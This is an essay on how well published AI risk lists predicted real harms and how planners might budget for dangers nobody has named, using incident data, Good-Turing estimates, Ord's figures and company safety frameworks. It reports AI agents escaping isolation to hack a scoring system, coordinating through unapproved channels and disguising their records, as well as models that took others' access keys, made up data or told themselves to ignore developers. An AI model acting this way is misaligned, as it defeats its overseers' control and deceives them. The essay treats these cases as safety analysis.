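"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) had described the general danger of agents tampering with their own scoring ten years earlier. It recommended isolating agents from the scorer, and warned that a capable agent might see through a tripwire set to catch it. In 2026, the agents themselves set tripwires to collect information about the scorer.

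The agents' cooperation and motive were less expected. The 2016 examples mostly involve a single robot, while the agents at OpenAI divided up work, and some risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest. Researchers had been studying secret collusion between AI agents since at least 2024, so cooperation was not a complete surprise, but none of the three lists had an entry for it. The motive was so unexpected that the first accounts got it wrong. In July, for example, The Decoder, citing OpenAI, reported that the agents' goal was to steal the test's solutions.

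The incident was also outside the scope of two of the lists because it was both a cyberattack and an accident. Amodei and colleagues had left out cyberattacks because they were writing about accidents, and Brundage and colleagues had left out accidents because they were writing about attackers. A planner with both lists would have had entries for agents that cheat and for criminals who hack with AI, but might still have had no plan for an agent that uses hacking to cheat on a task.

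Complete isolation would have stopped the agents whatever their motive, whereas guarding the answers more closely would not have stopped agents that wanted to understand the scorer. But the isolation failed, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt better security alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

The best warning may have come from OpenAI's own records. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, notes that agents had been using unapproved message boards during training since May, two months before the attack. If anyone had noticed this and followed it up, it would have been more useful than an entry on any list. However, Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the team, adds that the agents that disguised what they had done in their own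 records were nearly always trying to fool the automatic scorer and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

### Scoring the lists

| Danger and date of forecast | Kind of harm | Mechanism | Size | Timing | Effect of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, 2016 | Right | Right | Not stated | Right direction, no date | Known remedies have not stopped it |
| Impersonation fraud, 2018 | Right | Right | Not stated | Right | Unknown |
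| Automated hacking, 2018 | Right | Partly right | Not stated | A few years too early | Restricted access gave defenders some time |
| Machine-written fake news, 2018–2019 | Wrong for GPT-2 | Text fooled readers, but few misused it | Too high | Too early | Little |
| Election deepfakes, 2018 | Fakes appeared, with little known effect | Right about the fakes | Too high for 2024 | Right about the fakes | Unclear |
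| Harm from humanlike chatbots, 2021 | Partly right | Partly right | Far too low | Not stated | Little before 2025 |
| Agents tampering with their scoring, as at Hugging Face, 2016 | Right in general | Missed the cooperation and the motive | Not stated | Not stated | Isolation failed |

The lists were strongest on the kind of harm, which is also the easiest question for a long list to get right. They were weakest on the size of the harm, mostly because they didn't include estimates of it. That is understandable in a research paper, but the lists are almost no help to someone with a fixed budget who has to know whether a danger deserves 1% of the money or 30%. The table's seven rows are selected prominent cases, so the share of correct answers in it is not a success rate for the lists.

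### Matching incidents to the lists

A fairer test would use every recorded incident instead of the famous ones. Rao and colleagues came close by comparing three collections: 37,401 mentions of risk by developers in model descriptions on Hugging Face, 967 risks that researchers had named in 43 frameworks, and 869 incidents up to January 2025 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports. A language model sorted the developers' risks and the incidents into seven categories.

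| Category | Share of developers' mentions | Share of researchers' risks | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about biased or toxic output (44%) and technical failures (37%), which made up 27% and 24% of incidents. Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers have a blind spot for malicious use, which made up 22% of incidents. That is clearly true of developers, whose share was less than a fifth of that. "Blind spot" seems too strong for researchers, whose share was 17%, not far from the share among incidents.

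The MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker contains no more than three social, economic or environmental incidents in any year, but such figures don't show that researchers worried too much about jobs and the environment. A company that quietly hires fewer people does not produce a news story about an AI incident. Li and colleagues make the same point about addiction, isolation and the loss of critical thinking, which build up over months without a single event to report. The 2% for overreliance is therefore a poor guide to the harm from dependence on chatbots, especially as the data end before most of the reports of delusions.

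Even sudden harms often go unrecorded. TIME reports that journalists cover only some of them, and that not all of those reach the database. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* presents a classification of 1,600 incidents but describes its patterns as only indicative, because reporting is voluntary and nobody has systematically checked the classification.

Incident records also go out of date as the technology changes. Li and colleagues cite a study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, in which most of the harm was not malicious and fell on the person using the system. When they analyzed 499 incidents involving only generative AI, they found that malicious use contributed to 198 of them, about 40%, and that most of the victims had not been using the system. A planner who relied on the older record would have focused on protecting users from faulty software and paid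 too little attention to people using AI to harm others.

Some of the lists' entries did very well by this measure. Weidinger and colleagues had warned that language models would cause harm by giving false information in fields such as medicine and law. Li and colleagues later found a group of incidents in which people had presented a model's fabrications to a court. Of the 41 kinds of harm they identified, earlier lists had missed only one, the flooding of places such as magazine submission pages and job portals with machine-made material. This is limited evidence of foresight, because Li and colleagues had built their categories from two earlier lists, one of which had already been tested on reported incidents and was therefore partly a record of past harms.

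A list's categories can hide what it missed. *The AI risk repository* (2024), in which MIT researchers collected the 967 risks, started from the 2021 list because that list was widely cited and its categories were common in other lists. The researchers had to add a seventh category, for failures of the AI system itself. Their version now has 24 subdivisions, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), and people use it to sort incidents as well as forecasts. The seventh category accounts for 24% of the incidents in Rao and colleagues' comparison.

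Rao and colleagues also sorted the developers' risks using a version of the scheme without that category. Many technical failures then had no suitable category, and the language model put them under biased and toxic output, whose share rose from 44% to more than 62%. Because every risk was still assigned a category, readers could not have told from the totals that one was missing.

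## Estimating how much danger lies outside the list

A planner dividing a budget needs some idea of how much danger a list leaves out. An engineer can estimate how often a generator fails by counting past failures, but this method doesn't work for kinds of failure that nobody has identified. Philosophers and economists have worked out some rules for reasoning about dangers nobody can describe, though these rules don't produce a number. Incident records, experiments and expert judgement can each provide a rough estimate.

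### "None of the above"

In Bayesian reasoning, a person gives each hypothesis a probability, then raises or lowers it according to how well the hypothesis predicted new evidence. The probabilities must add up to 100%, so the list must cover every possibility. Bayesians therefore add a catch-all hypothesis, which states only that every other hypothesis on the list is false. The residual category on a list of dangers is a catch-all hypothesis.

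The difficulty comes when new evidence arrives, because a catch-all doesn't predict anything in particular. Suppose an AI system starts deleting files. Its engineers give a 40% chance to a faulty instruction, 40% to tampering and 20% to something else. They then find a pattern in the records that a faulty instruction would produce 10% of the time and tampering 2% of the time. How often would "something else" produce it? Nobody can say, and the result depends heavily on the guess:

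| Guess for "something else" | Faulty instruction | Tampering | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 80% | 16% | 4% |
| 50% of the time | 27% | 5% | 68% |

A faulty instruction is five times as likely as tampering in both rows. The philosopher Wesley Salmon therefore proposed comparing theories only with each other, which leaves the catch-all out of the calculation. A planner can then rank the named dangers, but can't say how probable any of them is or how much to set aside for dangers outside the list.

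*New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2015) keeps the catch-all but gives it a set of probabilities instead of a single one. If the catch-all's probability is somewhere between 5% and 40%, a named danger that accounts for half of the remainder has a probability between 30% and 47.5%. The range reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure would, but it also makes the estimate for every named danger vaguer.

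### Alternatives nobody had thought of

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher of science Kyle Stanford gave a historical reason for taking the catch-all seriously. Scientists often accept a theory because it beats every rival they can think of. Stanford argued that they have repeatedly failed to think of an equally well-supported rival that later scientists accepted. Today's scientists are probably in the same position. The ozone models of 1984, which left out the reactions on Antarctic clouds, illustrate the problem.

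Critics answer that science now has far more people looking for alternatives. Stanford has replied that peer review and large grants discourage researchers from pursuing unusual ideas. Both effects are plausible, and the record of AI forecasts doesn't settle which is stronger. Stanford's argument means we can't call a danger probable just because it is the most likely one on a list. It also justifies reserving some probability for dangers outside the list, but it doesn't establish whether that should be 2% or 50%.

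### What happens when the list grows

Someone eventually thinks of a danger that was not on the list. Philosophers call this awareness growth, and it differs from ordinary learning because the person had no earlier probability to update. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013 that the old possibilities should keep their relative probabilities. Suppose a planner gave 62.5% to danger A and 37.5% to danger B, and then gives 10% to a new danger. A falls to 56.25% and B to 33.75%, so A is still five-thirds as likely as B.

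That planner had no catch-all category, so adding the new danger reduced the share of everything else. A planner who had given 50% to A, 30% to B and 20% to a catch-all could take the new danger's share out of the catch-all and leave A and B unchanged. Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend splitting the catch-all in this way. But a surprise can also be evidence that the list was poor, in which case the catch-all should perhaps stay at 20% even after the new danger is given its own share.

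Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, deny that rational people must always keep the old ratios between probabilities when they think of a new possibility. For example, a planner might consider an accident inside an AI company three times as likely as an attack by criminals, without having thought that criminals could steal the model. Once the planner thinks of this, an attack should seem more likely relative to an accident. Karni and Vierø's rule is therefore reasonable only when the new possibility doesn't affect how likely the old ones are relative to each other.

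Philosophers also distinguish refinement, which divides a known possibility into finer ones, from expansion, which adds a possibility outside all the known ones. Splitting "fraud" into fraud by voice and fraud by text is a refinement. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that all awareness growth is refinement, because a catch-all already covers whatever people have not thought of, and they learn to tell its contents apart. On this view a catch-all is not defective, which supports having one but doesn't help anyone decide its size.

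People cannot predict which new danger they will think of, but Steele and Stefánsson note that people do seem able to expect to think of some. A planner can use that expectation, much as an insurer sets money aside for claims without knowing who will make them.

### Counting the kinds seen once

The missing mass is the probability that the next event will be of a kind not yet seen. The Good-Turing estimate of it is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of events. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on estimating the missing mass in the 1940s at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). Biologists now use the same idea to decide how many more genomes to sequence.

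Suppose a company records 100 incidents involving its customer service chatbot:

| Kind of incident | Times recorded |
|---|---|
| Wrong advice about refunds | 38 |
| Leaked personal details | 22 |
| Insults | 14 |
| Replies in the wrong language | 10 |
| Orders placed twice | 6 |
| Two further kinds | 2 each |
| Six further kinds | 1 each |

Six of the 100 incidents were the only one of their kind, so the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about 6%. This is because, if we remove one incident at random, its kind will be missing from the other 99 only if the incident is one of those six.

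If a kind has probability *p*, the chance that *n* incidents all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the expected missing mass is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)^*n* over all kinds. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by *n*. The expected number of such kinds is the sum of *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1), so the expected estimate is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1). This differs from the expected missing mass only by a factor of (1 − *p*) in each term, so the estimate is on average slightly too high, by an amount that shrinks as the record grows.

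Even a short record allows a rough estimate. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the average squared error in the worst case is about 0.62/*n*, where *n* is the number of incidents. With 100 incidents, the typical error could be as large as 8 percentage points, which is more than the 6% estimate. Reducing that worst-case error to one point would take about 6,200 incidents.

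A planner may also care about kinds of incident that have occurred too rarely to learn from. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good-Turing approach to such rare cases in machine learning systems, by counting conditions that a system has encountered fewer than some minimum number of times. In the chatbot record, the estimated chance that the next incident will be of a kind seen exactly once before is twice the number of kinds seen twice, divided by 100, or 4%. Adding the 6% for new kinds gives a 10% chance that the company will have at most one earlier example to learn from.

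The published summaries of AI incidents in the previous section don't report how many kinds occurred only once, but they give enough detail to limit the Good-Turing estimate. Rao and colleagues sorted 869 incidents into seven broad categories, and even the smallest contained about 17, so the estimate is zero. Li and colleagues found 41 kinds of harm in 499 incidents. If each incident counts under one kind, at most 40 kinds can have occurred only once, so the estimate is at most 8%. Treating every incident as its own kind would give 100%. The estimate therefore depends on how finely people sort the incidents, and a planner should sort them by which protection would have worked. Two frauds count as one kind, for example, if a phone call to a known number would have stopped both.

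### Why the count fails for the worst dangers

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that incidents are independent and that the probability of each kind stays the same. Neither is true of AI. If the company lets its chatbot make payments, the 6% is immediately out of date, because the old record contains nothing about payment fraud. Technology can also change how quickly new kinds of incident appear. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Toby Ord warned that AI may speed up biology and so create new risks faster than people can anticipate them. About 700 AI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and it is unclear how many independent incidents that should count as.

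The company can test whether the kinds of incident are changing by making the estimate from the first half of its record and comparing it with the share of incidents in the second half that were of a new kind. If the estimate was 6% and 20% were new, the kinds are probably changing.

Even a steady record would be weak evidence about catastrophes. A kind of incident that accounts for one in 1,000 incidents has a 90% chance of being absent from a record of 100. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no method can estimate a small missing mass to within a given percentage of its true value for every possible probability distribution. An estimate of zero when the true value is 0.1% is a tiny error in counting incidents, but it matters if that 0.1% includes a catastrophe.

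Counting incidents also ignores how much harm each one does. Suppose a familiar chatbot incident costs $10,000 on average, and an incident of a new kind costs $1 million because nobody has prepared for it. New kinds would then account for 86% of the expected cost, though they make up only 6% of incidents. The three best-known reactor meltdowns each had a different trigger: a stuck valve at Three Mile Island, a safety test at Chernobyl and a tsunami at Fukushima. Because each cause occurred only once, the Good-Turing estimate is 100%. That figure is almost useless with only three events, but severe accidents may be less likely than minor ones to have a cause seen before.

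### Correcting a residual that someone has stated

A planner without a long record can start from a stated residual and raise it, because people who saw a pruned fault tree put too little under "other". The mechanics gave "other" 22% instead of 44%. Doubling every residual would turn 60% into 120%, so it is better to multiply the odds (the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't). The mechanics' odds should have been 2.8 times as high, and those of the students who made the largest error 5.4 times as high.

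| Stated residual | Corrected by the mechanics' error | Corrected by the students' error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 22% |
| 10% | 24% | 38% |
| 20% | 41% | 57% |

These corrections are large because the experimenters had removed major causes. Mischief accounted for only 3% of failures in the mechanics' full tree. If the diagram had left out only mischief, and the mechanics had again moved two-fifths of the missing share into "other", they would have put "other" at about 7% when it should have been 9%. The right correction therefore depends on how much is missing from the list, which is what the planner is trying to find out.

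The correction also assumes that whoever estimated the residual made the usual mistake. That is probably true of someone who treated it as an ordinary last entry. But someone who thought hard about unknown dangers may have already allowed for the mistake, in which case correcting the figure again would exaggerate the risk.

### Ord's odds for the unforeseen

Ord did think about unknown dangers separately. *The Precipice*, Ord's 2020 book, contains a table of the chance that each danger will cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years. The term covers human extinction and any collapse or oppressive order from which humanity could never recover. The main entries, as reproduced in the database that Aird (2020) compiled, are:

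| Danger | Chance in 100 years |
|---|---|
| AI that does not share human values | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| All natural dangers | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

Unforeseen dangers make up 20% of Ord's total of one in six, and "other" dangers another 12%. (His individual estimates add up to 19%, partly because he rounded them. As shares of that sum, the figures are 18% and 11%.) Only the unforeseen dangers belong in a residual category. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* explains that "other" covers five things Ord could name: dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments.

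Ord cautions that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. If only the unforeseen entry were off by that much, its share of the summed entries could be as low as 7% or as high as 39%. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* doubts that anyone can be even that precise about such risks. It also finds the two categories surprisingly high, since the unforeseen dangers alone come to about 33 times the risk from nuclear war.

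In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord did not publish new figures, because the old ones were rounded and none had changed much. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, the risk from nuclear war had risen, and the evidence on pandemics and AI was mixed. He did not mention the unforeseen category. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview published in August 2026, he gave 2038 as his median date for AI able to transform the world, but the interview's published summary contains no new table of risks.

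Critics have mostly disputed Ord's estimates for the named dangers. Fodor (2020) put the risk from AI at 0.05% and the chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic at 0.0002%, while warning readers not to take either number very seriously. Substituting these numbers into Ord's table and leaving the rest unchanged raises the share of total risk from unforeseen dangers to 58%. Fodor might not accept that share, because someone who finds Ord too gloomy about AI would probably also find him too gloomy about unknown dangers. A planner who takes the estimate for unforeseen dangers from one person and the estimates for named dangers from another can therefore get a meaningless answer.

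A more direct objection to Ord's figure is that if unforeseen technology had a one in 30 chance of destroying humanity's future within a century, people should already have seen smaller disasters of the same kind. Suppose disasters that each killed a tenth of humanity were ten times as common as existential ones. They would occur about once every 300 years, and the chance of a century without one would be about 72%. Their absence is therefore only weak evidence against Ord's figure. The unexpected harm from asbestos and CFCs doesn't support his figure, because it was far smaller.

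### Other people's residuals

Aird's database can also be used to calculate a residual that nobody stated. At the 2008 Oxford conference, the median estimate of the total chance of human extinction before 2100 was 19%. The medians for the separate dangers, counting nuclear war as part of all wars, add up to about 16.6%. The difference of 2.4 points is 13% of the total. The medians for separate dangers need not add up to the median for the total, so this is only a hint of how much risk the participants thought lay outside the questionnaire.

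For AI alone, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* reports the views of 75 researchers, out of 135 invited, on what the cause would be if AI led to an existential catastrophe. They divided 100% of the probability among five described scenarios and "other scenarios". The median for "other" was 20%, compared with 10 to 12.5% for each of the five. The mean for "other" was 25%, which is a better measure of its share because the means add up to 100% and the medians may not.

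Unlike the students with the car diagram, these researchers gave "other" more than an equal share, which would have been about 17% for each of six entries. But some of them could name the dangers they meant. They described their scenarios in comments, and most of those scenarios had no public write-up. The definition of catastrophe was also broad enough to include a nuclear war that better AI could have prevented, although some respondents may not have read it that way. The respondents' median rating of their own confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

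### Why the answers differ

| Method | Share outside the list | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Good-Turing, invented chatbot record | 6% | Next recorded incident |
| Good-Turing, 499 real AI incidents | At most 8% | Next recorded incident |
| Stated residual of 10%, corrected | 24 to 38% | Whatever the planner was dividing |
| Oxford conference, 2008 | About 13% | Human extinction before 2100 |
| AI researchers' survey | 25% | Existential catastrophe involving AI |
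| Ord, 2020 | About 20% | Existential catastrophe within 100 years |

The low figures are for ordinary incidents, which are common enough that most kinds have already happened. The higher figures are mostly for catastrophes that have never happened, so people know much less about what could cause them. A planner can believe without contradiction that 6% of next year's incidents will be of a new kind and that 20% of the danger of a catastrophe comes from causes nobody has named.

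The figures also depend on what the list already covers. Someone who adds five good entries to a short list should lower the residual, even though the world is no safer. A residual of 20% copied from Ord's table would be too low for a list of three entries, and perhaps too high for a much longer one. Aird also notes that many of the people who made estimates for catastrophe had probably seen one another's, so those estimates are not fully independent.

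### Is any such number arbitrary?

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasts of human extinction from AI are far too unreliable to be useful to governments. It accepts that there are "unknown unknowns" and that concrete evidence of an existential danger may come too late. The objection about unreliability is even stronger for dangers nobody has described. People can test parts of a threat model for an AI-assisted biological attack, but if Ord had written 1 in 300 for unforeseen dangers instead of 1 in 30, no experiment could have shown which estimate was better.

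The economist G. L. S. Shackle avoided the problem by rating possibilities according to how surprising they would be. These ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total, so adding an unknown danger doesn't lower the ratings of the known ones. But a planner with a fixed budget still has to decide how much to spend on each danger.

When a figure for unlisted dangers is criticised as arbitrary, the usual reply is that leaving the category out amounts to setting it at zero. Zero is the only value that the record clearly contradicts. People who listed the dangers of refrigerator gases in 1930 thought of poison and fire, but their list was incomplete. That is a good reason to use a figure above zero, but it does not favour 20% over 5%.

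For ordinary incidents, planners can make their estimate less arbitrary by writing it down and checking it against what happens. If a regulator expects 10% of next year's AI incidents to be of new kinds and 30% are, it should raise its estimate and look for what its list is missing. It would have to fix the categories in advance, or it could classify incidents to fit almost any estimate. Nobody can check an estimate for human extinction this way, so any figure for catastrophes outside the list will remain a judgement, best stated as a range.

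## Dividing an AI risk budget between named and unnamed dangers

Nobody can design a specific safeguard against a danger no one has described, so money set aside for unnamed dangers has to go to general-purpose measures, which work against many dangers at once. The right amount depends on how much risk the unnamed dangers pose and on how well these measures work.

### A budget of 100 units

Suppose a funder has 100 units of money and has named three dangers: criminals using AI to make a biological weapon, criminals using AI to automate hacking, and AI agents escaping their developer's control. The funder expects these to cause 40%, 25% and 15% of the harm from AI over the next decade, and unnamed dangers to cause the other 20%. Each named danger has one specific measure against it. A package of general-purpose measures, such as incident reporting and the ability to withdraw a model, is 40%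 as effective as a specific measure but works against every danger.

| Measure | Biological attack (40% of harm) | Hacking (25%) | Escaped agents (15%) | Unlisted (20%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Finding and fixing software flaws | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Isolating AI agents | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 15 |
| General-purpose measures | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40 |

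A measure's score is the share of harm it applies to multiplied by how well it works. In practice, isolating agents would also prevent some hacking, but ignoring this keeps the arithmetic simple.

Returns usually diminish as spending grows. Assume that quadrupling the spending on a measure doubles its effect, so that 25 units spent on a specific measure prevent 40% of the harm from the danger it targets and 100 units prevent 80%. Assume also that the effects of different measures can be added together.

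Under the best split, one more unit would do equal good whichever measure the funder spent it on. If a measure with score *a* gets *x* units, its benefit is proportional to *a*√*x*, and the benefit of one more unit is proportional to *a*/√*x*. This is equal across all four measures when *x* is proportional to *a*². The squares of the scores are 1,600, 625, 225 and 1,600, which add up to 4,050. General-purpose measures therefore get 1,600/4,050 of the budget, or 39.5 units. DNA screening also gets 39.5, fixing software 15.4 and isolating agents 5.6.

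Unlisted dangers cause 20% of the harm in this example, but general-purpose measures get almost 40% of the money because they also protect against the named dangers. Even a funder who was certain that the list was complete would give general-purpose measures 29.5 units. They would get the same amount if they did nothing against unlisted dangers, which would then justify no spending of their own. A danger's share of the money can also be smaller than its share of the harm if other funders have already paid for the cheapest protection.

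### Which estimate matters more

The table shows how many of the 100 units should go to general-purpose measures if the three named dangers keep their relative sizes.

| Share of harm from unlisted dangers | General measures work 20% as well | 40% as well | 60% as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 32 | 51 |
| 20% | 14 | 40 | 60 |
| 40% | 22 | 54 | 72 |

The best split changes a lot with the residual, but misjudging the residual has little effect on the harm prevented. If a funder assumes 20% when the true figure is 5% or 40%, the harm prevented is within half a percentage point of what it would have been had the funder known the true figure. Misjudging the general-purpose measures matters more. If they work only 20% as well as specific ones instead of 40%, the funder loses 1.9 points, and if they don't work at all, 8.8 points. Leaving them out when they do work 40% as well cuts the harm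 prevented from 50.9% to 39.6%.

Estimates of the residual vary widely, but the funder in this example doesn't need a precise figure. It would be more useful to find out how well incident reporting or withdrawal works. The conclusion also depends on the assumed returns, which favour spending a little on everything. If a reporting system needs 10 units before it catches anything, spending 5 on it achieves nothing.

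### Anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued for general-purpose protection in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He distinguished anticipation, predicting and preventing dangers, from resilience, the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they appear. People can imagine far more dangers than will ever prove real, and they can't tell in advance which ones will. Guarding against them all would use up money and block new technologies that might make people safer, but wealth, knowledge and skilled people are useful whatever happens. Wildavsky accepted anticipation for dangers that are likely and well understood. The "fix on failure" policy for the year 2000 problem relied almost entirely on resilience.

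David Collingridge described a difficulty for both strategies in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. American regulators could have stopped leaded petrol in 1925 at little cost, but they had no proof that it harmed the public. By the 1970s they had much better evidence, but millions of cars needed the fuel. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that are cheap to reverse, and watching for signs of error. A planner therefore has to fund resilience early, before people come to depend on the technology.

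The main objection to resilience is that nobody would be left to learn from a disaster that ended humanity. Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that trial and error is therefore unworkable for such dangers. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". Because developers can't wait to see severe harms first, they have to prepare for them before there is clear evidence that AI has the abilities that would cause them.

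One reply, which Shah and colleagues rely on, is that smaller failures usually come before large ones. They assume that AI's general abilities will not jump suddenly as developers gradually add computing power and research effort, so developers can test their protections and discover mistaken assumptions as they go. They think that if AI went from chatbots to replacing all human work in a single step, developers would very likely fail to foresee some major problem.

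Their assumption is about steps in development, not calendar time, since they also consider it plausible that AI will speed up its own research. Warning signs might then appear in the right order but only weeks apart. Someone also has to notice the signs and act on them. OpenAI's agents were using unapproved message boards two months before they attacked Hugging Face, and nobody acted.

Another reply is that resilience includes preparations made before the disaster, such as food reserves or a tested way to shut down every copy of a model. These don't depend on learning from the catastrophe, and they can work even if nobody predicted its cause. The objection is therefore decisive against simply waiting for failures and fixing them, but it doesn't favour spending everything on named dangers, because nobody can design specific measures for a danger that hasn't been described. Still, some general-purpose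 measures will do little against the worst unlisted dangers. Incident reporting, for example, is useless if the first incident is a catastrophe that leaves no chance to recover.

### Which dangers developers and governments track

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies AI companies have published for managing severe risks. Common features include conditions for halting development and procedures for updating the policy. OpenAI has two such documents, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out its own approach, and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet European and Californian rules. The other main company documents are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary and helps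 companies show they comply with EU law. The *International AI Safety Report* (second edition, February 2026) summarizes the evidence for governments but is not binding.

| Document | Dangers tracked | How a new danger is added | Provision for unlisted dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | It must meet five criteria | Five "Research Categories" that may be added later |
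| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Review at least once a year | A response plan for many types of incident |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Known and new chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | The board approves a change to the policy | A plan to log and analyse all critical AI development work |
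| Google DeepMind, September 2025 version | Weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misaligned AI | Staff identify a foreseeable path to severe harm | Repeated testing as abilities grow |
| EU code | The same four as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Companies must look for other risks themselves | Open-ended testing and incident reports |
| International report, 2026 | Eight areas, from AI-assisted crime to loss of human autonomy | The writers revise each edition | A chapter on making society more resilient |

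OpenAI's five criteria are the most explicit rule for adding a danger. The company must be able to identify a causal pathway to the harm and measure the capability that would enable it. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must not have been possible with the tools available around 2021, and its effects must be immediate or beyond repair. These criteria keep out vague fears, but they also exclude every danger whose mechanism nobody has worked out. For example, damage to the ozone layer from CFCs would have failed the first criterion until 1974.

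The Research Categories soften this rule by covering dangers that OpenAI studies until it can measure them well enough to track, including deliberately poor performance on safety tests and undermining safeguards. But someone has to think of a danger before it can be added to these categories. In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI had promised to keep searching for unknown categories of catastrophic risk.

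Law can also change which dangers a company lists. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. A year later, the company's Frontier Governance Framework listed harmful manipulation because the EU code requires companies to assess it. OpenAI describes its approach to this danger as exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing before release.

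The table of thresholds in Anthropic's policy has no row for hacking, although the company restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Anthropic says the policy covers the catastrophic risks it considers most important and is not meant to be comprehensive. The restriction shows that a company can act on a danger outside its main list if its staff see it in time. The policy also requires Anthropic to publish a report every three to six months explaining how it chose which threat models to assess. This makes it easier for outsiders to dispute the choice than if they saw only the finished list.

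Shah and colleagues group dangers by the kind of protection needed: misuse by people, misalignment (an AI system knowingly acting against its developer's intent), honest mistakes, and structural risks that no single person or system causes. An unforeseen attack by criminals still falls under misuse, and the access controls used against other misuse may stop it. These groups are much broader than a list of weapons, though Shah and colleagues say the groups are not exhaustive. They leave new dangers from superintelligence to future research, and they set structural risks aside because an AI developer has little power over them.

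The EU code goes furthest in requiring companies to search for dangers it doesn't name. Besides the four it lists, a company must consider others that could affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The International AI Safety Report has changed its list between editions, and the 2026 edition has a separate section on human autonomy, which covers dependence on AI companions. By then families had already sued chatbot companies over suicides.

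### A listed danger that still got through

In April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework described much of what later happened in the Hugging Face break-in, so the break-in is a weaker argument for spending on unlisted dangers than it may seem. The framework warned that a model able to hack and to work alone for long periods might get past the company's isolation and monitoring. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke out because it had underestimated the model's abilities. "For AI, you should expect the unexpected," said Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The agents' cooperation and motive were unexpected, but monitoring for the danger OpenAI had expected could have exposed both.

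In August 2026 OpenAI also found that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development at this level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had named the danger in advance but had no finished plan for it, a gap that the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already pointed out. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks, put its largest planned training run on hold and needed an approach that went beyond the framework. OpenAI let some work on Astra continue under stricter security.

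### Incident reporting and monitoring

People who collect incidents don't need to know what they are looking for. For example, reports of a rare nerve disease led American officials to stop the 1976 swine flu vaccinations after about 40 million people had been vaccinated. At the same rate, vaccinating 200 million would have led to five times as many cases of the nerve disease.

OpenAI began a similar practice for AI in September 2026, when it disclosed six incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes one model that searched public code for other people's access keys and then made up earnings data, and another that wrote itself instructions to ignore its developer's messages. Any employee can now flag a suspected case. OpenAI aims to publish clear cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12, though complex cases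 may take longer. The company adopted these rules voluntarily because the industry has no shared standard.

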